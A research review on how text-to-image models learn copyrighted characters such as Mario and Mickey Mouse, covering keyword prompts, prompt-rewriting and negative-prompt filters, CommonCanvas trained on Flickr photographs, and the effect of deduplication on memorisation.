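| Prompt given to Playground v2.5 | Characters detected |
|---|---|
| Character's name | 30.3 |
| 50 keywords, no name | 29.7 |
| 20 keywords, no name | 28.0 |
| 60-word description, no name | 21.0 |
| 5 keywords chosen from LAION captions, no name | 19.7 |
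| Name with one letter changed at random | 8 |
| Name with three letters changed at random | 1 |

Names produced about 60% of the characters. The study's main figure for descriptions is about 48%, or 24 characters, compared with 21 in the table. GPT-4 wrote 100 descriptions of each character, each about 60 words long, and the 24 matches the result for the description whose encoding was most similar to that of the character's name. The least similar description produced only 16 characters, so the choice of words makes a considerable difference.

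Short prompts are a better test than long descriptions of whether a model has learned a character. If a human illustrator who had never heard of Mario were told to draw a stout man with a bushy moustache, a red cap marked M and blue overalls, most people would recognise the result. A generator might also assemble him from the listed parts. The prompt "videogame, plumber" lists none of these parts, so if the cap and overalls appear anyway, the model must have learned to associate them with those words.

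To find effective short prompts, the researchers asked GPT-4 for 50 keywords per character and ranked them in several ways. They counted the captions in LAION-2B (the English part of LAION-5B) that contain both the keyword and the character's name, and made the same count in three text-only collections, C4, OpenWebText and The Pile. Another ranking used the similarity between the text encoder's representations of the keyword and the name. For a third, they had a language model pick the keywords most closely associated with the character.

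Keywords from LAION captions produced the most characters at most keyword counts. Five of them nearly matched a 60-word description, and twenty surpassed it, as did twenty chosen by text-encoder similarity. With 50 keywords, the model drew about as many characters as with the name. Not all of these words are generic, however. GPT-4 was asked for words that described the character's appearance or were "very related" to the character, which could include the name of a studio or a sidekick.

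Misspelled names mostly failed to produce the character, whereas adding an irrelevant word such as "dancing" to a correct name made little difference. "Thandiwe Newton" benefited from the more common spelling "Thandie", but a random misspelling lacks that benefit. An encoder splits text into fragments, and changing a letter may produce fragments that rarely or never appeared with the character in the training data.

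### What caption counts can and cannot show

The results are consistent with models learning these associations from caption statistics. Words that often appear beside a character's name in image captions can make a model produce the character, while strings that almost never appear there, such as misspellings, cannot. Anyone who writes a caption adds to those statistics, whether they work for Nintendo, run a fan site or sell mugs, and a caption for a home-made costume counts as much as one for an official poster.

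Unofficial captions may be an especially good source of indirect anchors. Studios have good reason to use a character's name, but a seller of unlicensed costumes has a reason to avoid it and might list a red cap, false moustache and overalls as a "video game plumber costume". That caption links the generic words to Mario's look more directly than almost anything Nintendo would write. The number of such listings in LAION is unknown.

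He and colleagues attribute the advantage of LAION keywords over keywords from ordinary text to the use of LAION in training image generators. The content of image captions may also explain it. Captions mostly mention what a picture shows, while articles and forum posts also discuss plots, sales and voice actors. A ranking based on captions might therefore favour visible traits, which would help with any image generator, whatever its training data. Testing this would require keywords from captions that the model was certainly not trained on.

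The ranking method is also crude. It counts how many captions contain both the character's name and a given keyword, so a common word like "red" can rank high even though it occurs with many other characters too. The ranking should reflect how strongly the keywords together point to one character, which a score like the pointwise mutual information described earlier would capture better. Even so, five keywords chosen this way did nearly as well as a paragraph.

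The study counted words in captions and did not sort the pictures by source. It was not designed to show whether the pictures captioned "Mario" or "plumber" were game art, fan art or photographs of cakes, and its results cannot settle that. A model trained only on official pictures and one trained only on derivative pictures could give the same results if the captions were similar.

### Removing the name, and then the words around it

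Attempts to stop a model from drawing characters also show how widely the association is spread. Some commercial services use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator. He and colleagues imitated this step with instructions that users had extracted from ChatGPT's DALL·E feature, adapted to stress copyright. On Playground v2.5, rewriting cut the number of detected characters from 30 to 14.

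Rewriting a prompt to remove a character's name does not always stop a model from producing the character. The new description can act as an indirect anchor, leading the model to the character without naming it. For "Mario", the rewritten prompt asks for a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a red shirt, blue overalls, a bushy moustache and a red cap. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained on average 0.67 of its top five LAION keywords, against 0.39 for those that did not.

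The researchers also tried negative prompts, which are lists of things to keep out of the picture. With f for the network's guess of the noise, as before, the generator combines two guesses at every step:

ε̂ = f(xₜ, t, n) + s · [f(xₜ, t, c) − f(xₜ, t, n)]

Here c is the prompt, n is the negative prompt, and s is the guidance scale, which was 3 for most of the image models in the study. The formula moves the picture away from what the network associates with n and towards what it associates with c. If there is no negative prompt, n is an empty caption.

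Using "Copyrighted character" as the negative prompt had no effect, probably because hardly anyone captions a picture that way. A negative prompt made of the character's name and ten keywords, five from LAION and five from the encoder ranking, lowered detections from 30 to about 21 when the user's prompt was still the name. Combined with rewriting the user's prompt, it lowered them to about 4. The pictures still fitted the general request, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey. With both measures, Stable Diffusion XL went from 33 characters to fewer than 2, and the video generator VideoFusion went from 28 to 11.

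Removing the name stopped about half the characters from appearing, and also steering the generator away from the name and the words around it stopped most of the rest. In practice, a service would first have to work out which character a prompt might produce. A language model asked whether a description resembled a copyrighted character was right 95% of the time on 200 descriptions of such characters and 200 ordinary prompts. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* extended this work in 2025 by adding instructions to the rewritten prompts, such as an instruction to make the character "legally distinct".

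That paper's instructions also include a request for a "novel interpretation" of the character, which can work only if the generator can follow instructions as well as match descriptions.

### Names and descriptions in 2026

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, March 2026) is a newer test from Sony AI, part of a group that owns games and film studios. It ran 1,809 prompts covering 201 celebrities, logos and characters through 14 widely used image generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4 and Nano Banana. Prompts with the name gave a recognisable result about 50% of the time, and prompts with only a description or keywords did so 27 to 28% of the time. Both figures count refusals as failures.

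These rates aren't comparable with the 60% and 48% of the earlier study. The list includes less famous subjects and real people, whom the generators reproduced least often, and the detector was a different model, Qwen3-VL. It was right on only 67.7% of a labelled test set and tended to report characters or logos that weren't there, so the true rates may be lower. The descriptions, written by a small language model, were also unreliable. One gives Wonder Woman, who has black hair, "long, flowing golden hair". Even so, the detector found recognisable content in 40 of the 56 Wonder Woman attempts that the researchers display. Only 28 of those prompts contained her name, so at least 12 successes came from prompts without it.

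Companies differ widely in what they block. Stability AI's hosted models refused about 1% of all prompts and Amazon's Titan Image G2 about 50%, while the three open models, which the researchers ran on their own machines, refused none. Two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of prompts with a name but far fewer of those without. These three produced recognisable results about equally often with or without a name. Titan also refused 29% of the 30-word descriptions and 42% of the 60-word ones, so it must check for more than a list of names. Such filters control what a service delivers but don't remove the association between words and characters from the underlying model.

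Less is known about current video generators. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) provides a dataset covering 50 copyrighted concepts, with videos from generators that receive only a prompt and from generators that also receive a picture. Only the videos made from a prompt alone are relevant here, because a character in the others may come from the user's picture.

How names get into captions has changed more than the filters have. *Lens* (2026), a report by Microsoft's Lens team, describes a generator trained on 800 million pictures. GPT-4.1 wrote all the captions, which average 109 words. Such a caption contains "Mario" only if the captioning model recognises him or gets his name from information supplied with the picture. In *Z-Image* (2025), the captioning model receives each picture's metadata, which the paper reports makes it much better at naming public figures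 and landmarks.

Machine-written captions could matter a good deal for derivative pictures. If a captioning model recognises the Mario poster in a street photograph, it can add the name that the photographer left out. If it doesn't, it will write something like "a cartoon man in a red cap", which strengthens the link between generic words and Mario's look. Nobody appears to have measured which happens more often.

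Fan sites can supply both the pictures and the names. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) released new captions for about 490 million images, about 11.3 million of them from Danbooru, a site where anime fans post and tag pictures. The tags commonly include the character's name. When the new caption keeps that name, the link between the character's name and look comes entirely from fans.

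Other developers start from the name. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Alibaba reduced more than 100 million entries in Wikidata, a public database, to about 3 million well-known names. The team searched the web for pictures of each and used a vision-language model to keep the accurate ones. Together with a second method that starts from images, this produced about 27 million pairs, or roughly nine per name, on top of a general collection of 440 million images. Wikidata has entries for many fictional characters. A check for accuracy might discard a clumsy drawing of Mario and keep a good one, but nothing about it favors Nintendo's drawing over a skilled fan's.

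Prompt rewriting is no longer used only to block content. The Lens team calls it standard practice and uses a rewriting model to expand short requests into prompts that resemble the training captions. A rewriter given "videogame plumber" could add Mario's name, so a test of a commercial service may measure the language model's associations as well as the image network's. For one benchmark, the Lens team told its rewriter not to infer a copyrighted character from generic tags unless the user names it. That keeps the name out of the prompt, but the image network can still produce the character from the tags alone.

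## Models trained without the official images

Web collections like LAION contain both film stills and fans' snapshots of nearly every famous character, so training a model on such a collection doesn't isolate what it would learn from the snapshots alone. CommonCanvas, a family of image generators, comes closer. A team from Cornell and the software company Databricks trained it only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *CommonCanvas*, wanted to match Stable Diffusion 2 without using scraped pictures of unclear ownership. Characters were a side issue for them, and the published evidence on characters consists of about two dozen generated pictures in three papers.

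### Flickr photographs with machine-written captions

The photographs come from YFCC100M, which Yahoo released in late June 2014. *YFCC100M* (2015) describes a collection of 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos that people uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr between 2004 and 2014. The uploads came from 578,268 users, according to *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015). Gokaslan and colleagues dropped the pictures whose licences forbid altered versions and downloaded the rest again at high resolution. That left 67 million photographs, 26 million of which can also be used commercially.

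Hardly any of the photographs had a usable caption. About 31% came with some text, but the supplement to *CommonCanvas* lists "OLYMPUS+DIGITAL+CAMERA" as the most common entry, attached to 184,889 photographs. The team therefore used BLIP-2, a captioning model from Salesforce, to write a short description of every picture.

Gokaslan and colleagues then trained two small models, S-C on the 26 million commercial photographs and S-NC on all 67 million. Both use the same design as Stable Diffusion 2, with about 865 million parameters in the image network. A large model, L-NC, has 2.6 billion. The small models were somewhat worse than Stable Diffusion 2, since people comparing pairs of pictures preferred the small models' pictures 37% and 38% of the time. The researchers found no significant difference between the large model and Stable Diffusion 2.

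For the prompt "an image of elsa from frozen", Stable Diffusion 2 produced a recognisable Elsa, the ice queen of Disney's 2013 film, but S-C did not. For "the lion king", Stable Diffusion 2 produced something like a film poster, with a misshapen Disney logo and animals resembling those in the film, while S-C's picture had neither the logo nor these animals.

### Telephoning

Gokaslan and colleagues coined the word *telephoning* for training on machine-written captions, after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along. In their example, BLIP-2 captions a Creative Commons picture of Snoopy from Wikipedia as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears", without his name. Given that caption as a prompt, CommonCanvas draws a dog that fits the description but doesn't look like Snoopy.

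The supplement writes the training goal as

maximise Σᵢ E[ log p(xᵢ | y) ], with y drawn from q(y | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a photograph, q is the captioning model, y is a caption it writes for that photograph, and p is the generator. Training maximizes the probability of each photograph given its caption.

BLIP-2 learned from LAION-400M, a smaller LAION collection, and Gokaslan and colleagues stress that CommonCanvas never had access to those pictures. They are right on this point, since a caption of a dozen words can't reproduce a film still. But the generator also learns from xᵢ, the complete Flickr photograph. If the photograph shows a Snoopy balloon, the network learns Snoopy's shape and colours, whatever the caption calls him. Without the name, it ties that look to "black and white cartoon dog" instead of to "Snoopy". If most pictures with such captions showed Snoopy, the description would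 become an indirect anchor for him, much as "videogame, plumber" is for Mario.

BLIP-2's captions can also include a character's name. The supplement shows three pictures with their BLIP-2 captions. One caption is "an image of elsa from frozen", which is word for word the prompt in the Elsa test, and another is the word "pikachu" repeated ten times. The supplement doesn't say whether those pictures belong to the training set, but they show that BLIP-2, which learned from web data, can recognise a character and write the name. It presumably does this more reliably for a careful costume or an official toy than for a child's drawing, so the derivative pictures captioned with a character's name in CommonCanvas's training data are probably the more accurate ones.

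No one appears to have published a count of how often the captions name a character, though it would be easy to do because the team released the captions with the photographs. In Willison and Baio's LAION sample, 520 of 12.1 million captions mentioned Mickey Mouse. At the same rate, the 26 million commercial photographs would include roughly 1,100 such captions, and all 67 million roughly 2,900. Both numbers are well above the few hundred pictures that Verma and colleagues estimated a model needs to learn a celebrity's face. The rate could be lower because BLIP-2 drops names, or higher because Flickr has many holiday photographs from theme parks. Character names could also be counted in Flickr's user-typed tags, which 69% of the photographs have, about seven on average.

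The generator was also trained on each photograph many times. The supplement's figures for speed and training time imply that a full run processes more than two billion pictures, counting repeats. If S-C's run was that long, it processed each of its 26 million photographs roughly 80 times or more, so even a few hundred snapshots of a character would have been used tens of thousands of times in total.

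### Characters that CommonCanvas draws anyway

Gokaslan and colleagues themselves reported an exception. They gave S-NC six prompts, most of which suggest a famous character or artwork without naming it. The model produced pictures close to Elsa, Indiana Jones with Harrison Ford's face, and Harry Potter. The researchers judged that its pictures resembled the characters less closely than Stable Diffusion 2's did.

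The Indiana Jones picture is the most interesting of the three because a whip and a fedora don't specify a face. By contrast, "a teenage wizard with round glasses" already describes much of Harry Potter, and a blonde woman in a pale blue dress is an obvious way to draw an "ice princess". The model must have learned to associate Indiana Jones's outfit with Harrison Ford's face from somewhere, and photos of fans in costume don't show Ford's face.

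*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the limits of making models forget, uses Mickey Mouse as an example. It shows a Mickey that CommonCanvas generated for the prompt "Mickey Mouse" beside a photograph from the training data. According to the paper, the only Mickeys in that data come from personal photographs, such as those that visitors took at Disney World. A. Feder Cooper also worked on CommonCanvas and knows the dataset, but the paper doesn't describe a search that would confirm the claim.

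Alkhatib and colleagues went furthest, showing ten pictures of five characters generated by CommonCanvas-XL-C, a later and larger model. The model's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists as training data only photographs with the two licence types that make up the commercial set of 26 million.

| Model | Prompt | Published result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-C | "an image of elsa from frozen" | Not Elsa | Gokaslan and colleagues |
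| S-C | "the lion king" | None of the film's characters | Gokaslan and colleagues |
| S-NC | "ice princess" | Close to Elsa | Gokaslan and colleagues |
| S-NC | Archaeologist with whip and fedora | Close to Indiana Jones, with Ford's face | Gokaslan and colleagues |
| S-NC | Teenage wizard with round glasses | A likeness to Harry Potter | Gokaslan and colleagues |
| Version not stated | "Mickey Mouse" | Mickey Mouse | Bogen and colleagues |
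| XL-C | Characters' names, some with added words | SpongeBob, Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader, Iron Man | Alkhatib and colleagues |

### Chosen pictures and "absent" characters

None of these results comes with a success rate. Alkhatib and colleagues give their full settings, so others can reproduce the pictures, but the settings vary between pictures. They used six seeds (the numbers that fix the starting noise) and guidance scales between 10 and 20. The guidance scale is the factor s from the formula for negative prompts, which He and colleagues mostly set to 3. A scale of 15 exaggerates a weak association until it dominates the picture, so these outputs may overstate how well the model learned SpongeBob, although guidance can't create an association that the network lacks.

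The seeds, which are 1, 2, 5, 15, 42 and 123, are weak evidence about the missing rates. Programmers pick 42 and 123 out of habit, and the others are what you would expect if someone counted up from 1 until a good picture appeared. Such small numbers would be very unlikely if only one seed in a thousand gave a recognisable character. Both Mickeys also came from the same seed and scale, with slightly different prompts. The true rates could still be anywhere from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent, since nobody outside the team knows how many prompts and scales they tried.

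Alkhatib and colleagues argue that a model can produce unwanted content even if its developer never trained on the material in question, so deleting data doesn't guarantee clean outputs. One picture per character was enough to make this point. Showing that derivative pictures can teach a character also takes only a few successes, provided the data contain no canonical pictures.

Their paper is confusing about what the training data contain. It says that SpongeBob imagery is absent, and that the data include no copyrighted imagery of Marvel, Disney or Lucasfilm characters. Yet it also prints a picture labelled "dataset instance" for each of the five characters. Two of these pictures have a censor bar, presumably over somebody's face. In an appendix, the authors suggest that the model generalised from openly licensed photographs containing some features of the characters. They seem to use "absent"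 to mean that the rights holders' own pictures are missing. The characters still appear in the data, so a model trained on them has had indirect exposure. The photographer's licence doesn't change this, because it covers the photograph and not the design of the costume or toy in it.

It also isn't certain that the official pictures are missing. Gokaslan and colleagues selected photographs by licence, and they don't report removing any because of their content. Flickr users also upload screenshots, scans of comics and photographs of their television, and they can put a Creative Commons licence on a film still that isn't theirs. Such pictures are probably rare in a collection made up mostly of people's own photographs. A model would need at least a few hundred of them showing the same character to learn its appearance that way, which is possible for Darth Vader but hard to believe for all five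 characters.

Some of the derivative pictures show Disney's own work. A visitor's photograph from Disney World may show a performer in a full Mickey head that Disney designed, or a statue that Disney commissioned, and it reproduces the design almost as well as a film frame does. CommonCanvas therefore tests whether photographs of characters in the real world can replace films and comics. It is a much weaker test of whether fan drawings or home-made costumes can do so by themselves.

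### Why the small model failed and the XL model succeeded

The table doesn't establish that larger models learn characters and smaller ones don't, because the two were never compared on the same character. Gokaslan and colleagues tested S-C on *Frozen* and *The Lion King*, while Alkhatib and colleagues tested XL-C on five others.

S-C may have failed on Elsa simply because its training data contained almost no pictures of her. *Frozen* reached cinemas in November 2013 and Yahoo released the photo collection about seven months later, so Flickr users had little time to photograph Elsa costumes, dolls and cakes. By contrast, people had been photographing Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader for the entire ten years that the collection covers. Timing can't explain the failure on *The Lion King*, which came out in 1994. But its main characters are lions, and photographs of a plush lion captioned "a stuffed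 lion" would do little to link lions to the film's title.

Other differences could matter too. XL-C's image network has the same design as Stable Diffusion XL's, with about three times as many parameters as S-C's, and its files include two text encoders where S-C has one. Alkhatib and colleagues used strong guidance and looked for successes, whereas Gokaslan and colleagues were presenting a model meant to avoid such outputs. The training photographs are the least likely explanation, since both models appear to have learned from the same 26 million. In the model card, a public description of CommonCanvas-XL-C, the developers warn that the model will do worse on some proper nouns because of the automatic captions, and call this "a feature not a bug".

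The models' weights are public, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could distinguish between these explanations. They would need to generate a few thousand pictures with each model, using the same characters, prompts, scales and seeds, and count how many a viewer recognises.

### What the text encoder already knew

The most serious objection to CommonCanvas as evidence is that its developers didn't train its text encoders. To make the comparison with Stable Diffusion 2 fair, Gokaslan and colleagues gave the small models the same text encoder, OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION. Stable Diffusion XL pairs an OpenCLIP encoder with one of OpenAI's, and CommonCanvas-XL-C also has two encoders. So although the image network was trained only on Flickr photographs, the text encoders that guided it had been trained on web pictures, including film stills.

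This kind of encoder learns by matching captions to images, so it may come to represent "SpongeBob SquarePants" much as it represents "yellow sponge with two front teeth, a white shirt and a tie". An image network that can draw sponges, teeth and ties could then draw SpongeBob without having trained on any picture of him. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) lends this idea some support. It traces Stable Diffusion's knowledge of objects and styles to particular layers, including layers of the text encoder, and removes or changes concepts by editing the model.

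The Elsa result suggests that the encoder alone isn't enough to produce a character. LAION gathered its pictures years after *Frozen* and must include many of Elsa, so S-C's encoder had ample opportunity to learn what her name means. But the image network was trained on almost no photographs of her, and the model didn't draw her. For Mickey, both the encoder and the photographs were available, and CommonCanvas drew him. This is what we would expect if the image network learned a character's appearance from photographs and the encoder gave at most some guidance. However, the evidence is one failed picture from one model and a few successful pictures from others, and S-NC's near-Elsa for "ice princess" complicates this explanation.

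A better version of this test needs no new training. Moana first appeared in 2016 and Grogu, the small green child from *The Mandalorian*, in 2019, so no Flickr photograph from before mid-2014 can show either one, though both could be in the encoders' web training data. If XL-C can draw Darth Vader by name but not Grogu, it learned its characters mostly from the photographs. If it can draw Grogu, the encoder alone can supply a character, and the other CommonCanvas characters are weak evidence of learning from photographs. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

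BLIP-2 is a lesser concern. It also learned from LAION images, but it supplies only captions, and a person captioning the same snapshots could also have written "Mickey Mouse". Using BLIP-2 affects which photographs are labeled with a character's name, but it doesn't change what the photographs show.

Until someone runs the Grogu test, the fairest reading of CommonCanvas is that photographs of toys, costumes and statues can probably teach a generator a famous character. It is reasonable to say that the image network learned such characters only from indirect exposure, but not that the whole system did, because its encoders had other sources.

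### A model that had never seen a painting

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) were more careful about the encoder in *Opt-In Art*, which tests whether a generator has to train on art before it can imitate an artist. They started with SA-1B, a collection of ordinary camera photographs, and filtered it twice. Searching the captions for art-related words removed 4.7% of the pictures, and using CLIP to score how closely each picture matched such words removed another 16.7%. They trained every part of the generator that handles pictures on the remaining 9.1 million, which included almost no art. For the text encoder they chose BERT, which was trained only on text, because CLIP might carry visual knowledge of art. BERT may still have learned from written descriptions that Van Gogh painted swirling skies.

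The team then collected 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists, 22 on average, and trained a small add-on for each artist to reduce two errors. The first was in predicting the noise added to the artist's paintings when the caption mentioned the style. The second was how far its predictions differed from the original model's when the caption didn't mention the style. Reducing the second error kept the style from appearing in unrelated images.

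People were shown reference paintings and asked which of two pictures matched the style better. They chose the new model over Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name 76.2% of the time. This slightly overstates the new model's advantage, because it had just been trained on hand-picked examples, while Stable Diffusion was given only a name. People chose the new model only 31.5% of the time when the alternative was Stable Diffusion with StyleAligned, a technique that copies the style of a reference picture, so broad training on art still helps.

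The study supports indirect exposure in one respect. Ren and colleagues found that a generator trained on photographs needs very few examples to learn a new kind of picture, which suggests that such a model could also learn to render a flat cartoon. For some styles, they estimated that ordinary photographs in the training data influenced the results. But the examples were the artists' own paintings, which are equivalent to official images of a character. A parallel test for characters would train a model that has never seen Mickey on 20 snapshots of Mickey toys.

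Their filtering also shows how difficult it is to keep something out of a dataset. The collection was meant to consist of natural photographs, but before filtering, 315 of 10,000 sampled pictures contained some form of art. After filtering, about 70 of 10,000 did, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, and none was a painting. At that rate, roughly 65,000 of the full set's 9.1 million pictures contain some art. The full set could also include as many as 2,700 paintings, even though the sample had none. Spread over all of art history, so few paintings couldn't have taught the model any one painter's style, so the conclusion holds, but an experiment on a single famous character would have less room for error.

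### Harry Potter in a language model

Alkhatib and colleagues offer a parallel from text. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich altered Llama 2, a language model from Meta, so that it would forget the *Harry Potter* novels. When Alkhatib and colleagues asked the altered model to name a magical sport played on broomsticks, it answered "Quaffle" and placed the game in Terry Pratchett's *Discworld*. When they asked it to name the missing creator of the Marauder's Map, it offered a hint about a student at Beauxbatons Academy.

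Both answers are wrong, as the sport is Quidditch and the missing man is Peter Pettigrew. They still use words that J. K. Rowling invented, so something of the books remains in the model. Alkhatib and colleagues suggest that such a model can still draw on sources like Wikipedia articles, which would be the textual counterpart of fan art. But Llama 2's training text very probably included passages from the novels, and the alteration may not have erased everything. The example therefore doesn't show whether the model is drawing on what remains of the books or on summaries of them. CommonCanvas, by contrast, never trained on the Disney films.

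### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would be to train the same generator once with only canonical pictures of a character, once with only derivative ones, and once with neither. This would cost much less than the price of training Stable Diffusion suggests. Verma and colleagues put one training run at $600,000, but the supplement to CommonCanvas puts a run with the team's faster methods at about $38,000 to $42,000. The dataset doesn't need to be huge either. Gokaslan and colleagues trained versions of Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.1 billion, 90 million, 10 million and 1 million LAION pictures, and quality fell only with 1 million.

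One training run can test many characters. An experiment could divide 60 characters into three groups of 20 and start with 10 million photographs, after a recognition network has removed any that show those characters. The first run would add film frames and comic panels for group A, snapshots and fan art for group B, and nothing for group C. The second and third runs would rotate the groups so that every character is tested in all three conditions. The three runs would cost about $120,000.

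Every added picture should have a caption that names the character and follows the same pattern in all conditions. Otherwise, differences between the runs could come from the captions rather than the pictures. The text encoder should never have been trained on images, as in *Opt-In Art*. The evaluation should use seeds fixed in advance, count every output, and rely on judges who don't know which run produced each picture. Bogen and colleagues, who discuss retrained models as possible evidence in copyright disputes, warn that two models trained on the same data can produce noticeably different outputs, so the three runs would need repeating at least once.

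Characters in the "neither" condition serve as a control. If the model can still draw them, some pictures were missed in the removal or the prompts revealed too much about how the characters look. Adding 100 pictures of some characters, 400 of others and 1,600 of others would also show how many toy photographs or fan drawings teach the model as much as one film still.

The hardest part is removing the official images, as the filtered photographs in *Opt-In Art* show, and using an invented character would avoid this step. An illustrator could draw a short comic about a new creature, and other people could make costumes, toys and fan drawings of it. The creature would not appear in any existing web crawl or in the training data of any existing encoder or captioning model, so any likeness in the output would have to come from the pictures the researchers added. A few hundred home-made costumes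 and drawings would cost little by the standards of this research. The weakness is that the creature would lack the decades of varied depictions that Mickey has.

Even if a model clearly learned a character from derivative pictures alone, that would show only that such pictures are sufficient. To find out whether they were the main way Stable Diffusion learned characters, researchers would have to train models on a realistic sample of web pictures, leaving out the official pictures in one run and the derivative ones in another. Lesser-known characters would be more informative than Mickey Mouse, because a web-scale collection probably holds enough pictures of him of both kinds for a model to learn him from either kind alone.

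## What deduplication removes and what it leaves

Popular pictures appear on the web many times because shops, news sites and fans repost the same files. Developers of image generators commonly remove repeated images from a dataset before training, a step called *deduplication*, to save computation and make the model less likely to copy individual images. Deduplication also changes the mix of pictures the model sees of a famous character, because a film poster may sit on hundreds of websites while a parent's photograph of a child in a Mario costume usually appears once.

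### Identical files, near-duplicates and shared subjects

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), who developed Meta's *SemDeDup* method for shrinking web datasets, sort repetition by how hard it is to find. Files that are identical byte for byte are the easiest to find. *Near-duplicates*, which show the same image with small changes such as a different crop, margin or colour filter, are harder. Pictures that only share a subject, such as photographs of two golden retrievers in two parks, are the hardest. For Mario, the three cases might be two downloads of one box cover, the same cover before and after a shop crops it, and photographs of two children in Mario costumes.

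A *file hash* is a short string computed from a file's bytes, so identical files have identical hashes. Saving a picture again as a new JPEG changes the bytes, and the hashes no longer match. A *perceptual hash* tolerates this kind of change. One common version shrinks the picture to a tiny grey grid and records whether each cell is brighter than its neighbour, so the hashes of two files showing the same image differ in only a few places. Cropping the picture or adding a border shifts the grid and usually prevents a match.

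Most large projects therefore compare *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a neural network produces for each picture. The usual measure for two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the lists of numbers representing two images point in the same direction. The meaning of a high score depends on how the network that produced the lists was trained. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so different photographs of the same kind of toy get fairly high scores. SSCD, which Meta trained to recognise altered copies, is meant to give high scores only to pictures that come from the same original.

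The boundary between copies and derivative pictures is still blurry. The dataset project *DataComp* (2023) found that its detector caught copies with altered proportions, compression, overlays and colours, as well as artistic renderings of the original. The detector might therefore treat a fan's close tracing of a publicity still as a copy.

Comparing every pair in a collection of 440 million pictures would take about 190 quadrillion comparisons. SemDeDup uses embeddings to sort the pictures into 50,000 clusters of similar ones and compares only pictures in the same cluster, which takes fewer than five trillion. It treats two pictures as duplicates if their similarity is at least 1 − ε and keeps only one picture from each group of duplicates. Abbas and colleagues needed about 110 hours of graphics-card time for this, compared with 11,541 hours to train a CLIP model on the full collection.

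The threshold ε determines what kind of repetition SemDeDup removes. With ε at 0.00095, it removed about 20% of the collection, mostly pictures that a person would call identical. With ε at 0.26, it removed 80%, and many of the pairs it found showed the same kind of thing but came from different originals. At that setting, it might remove one of two pictures of different children in Mario costumes.

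### How much of LAION repeats

LAION's developers removed repeated web addresses, which leaves copies of the same picture stored at different addresses. Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) estimated in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* that roughly 700 million of the collection's two billion images, about a third, are duplicates. They searched for duplicates using compressed CLIP embeddings, and about 91% of those they flagged also counted as duplicates under the stricter test of comparing uncompressed embeddings.

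Abbas and colleagues worked with LAION-440M, a smaller and more carefully filtered subset of LAION. At their strictest setting, 30% of its images had at least one duplicate, and at ε = 0.03, 50% did. Deduplication at ε = 0.03 removes only 28% of the images because it keeps one from each group of duplicates. Some images were repeated far more than others, with one cluster containing about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag and another about 318,000 copies of an icon that reads "Image not found".

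Captions repeat even more than pictures do. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), 54% of the captions in LAION's English subset occur more than once. Nobody appears to have published such figures for a single character, so we don't know how often official Mario art repeats on the web compared with fan art.

Developers of recent models remove similar proportions. *HiDream-I1* (2025) and *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), which describe two image generators, each report removing about 20% of the initial pictures with SSCD. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), on NVIDIA's video models, reports removing about 30% of video. Cosmos keeps the highest-resolution copy, which for a film image may well be the studio's own file.

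### The link between repetition and copying

The near-copy of Ann Graham Lotz's portrait comes from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues, 2023). The team found that most of the pictures they could extract from Stable Diffusion occurred at least 100 times in its training data. Even 100 copies are only about one in a million of the 160 million images they compared. But the team prompted the model with captions from the most repeated pictures, so they were unlikely to find less repeated ones, and they call the figure of 100 an upper bound.

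"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" also reports tests on pictures unlike anything else in the training data. Stable Diffusion copied none of the 10,000 most unusual pictures, while Google's Imagen, a larger model trained for longer on less data, reproduced 3 of 500. Repetition makes copying much more likely, but a big enough model can copy a picture that appears only once in its training data.

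The same study includes a parallel to character reproduction. Asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion drew an entirely recognisable Obama. The four nearest training pictures were all at a distance above 0.3, more than twice the study's limit of 0.15 for a copy, so the researchers did not count the picture as memorised. Removing repeated photographs of Obama would do little to prevent this kind of output, because the likeness comes from many different photographs.

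Nasr and colleagues tested deduplication on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. They removed 5,275 near-duplicates, retrained and generated about a million pictures. The number of training pictures reproduced in the output fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986. The comparison is rough, because the 1,280 came from 16 models that had each trained on half the set, while the paper describes the 986 as the output of one model.

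The researchers expected a larger effect in web-scale models, and a later test supports this. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, compares two small models of the same design, one trained on data without exact duplicates and the other on data without exact or near-duplicates. The developers prompted both models 500 times with each of the captions of the 350,000 most repeated pictures. The model trained without near-duplicates produced about a fifth as many suspected copies.

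### The same picture under different captions

Repeating a picture is not enough to make a model copy it. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, continued training Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small sets of pictures, some of which they repeated. Each repeated picture kept the same caption in one version and appeared with 20 different model-written captions in another. They measured copying by the similarity score that only the closest 5% of outputs exceeded.

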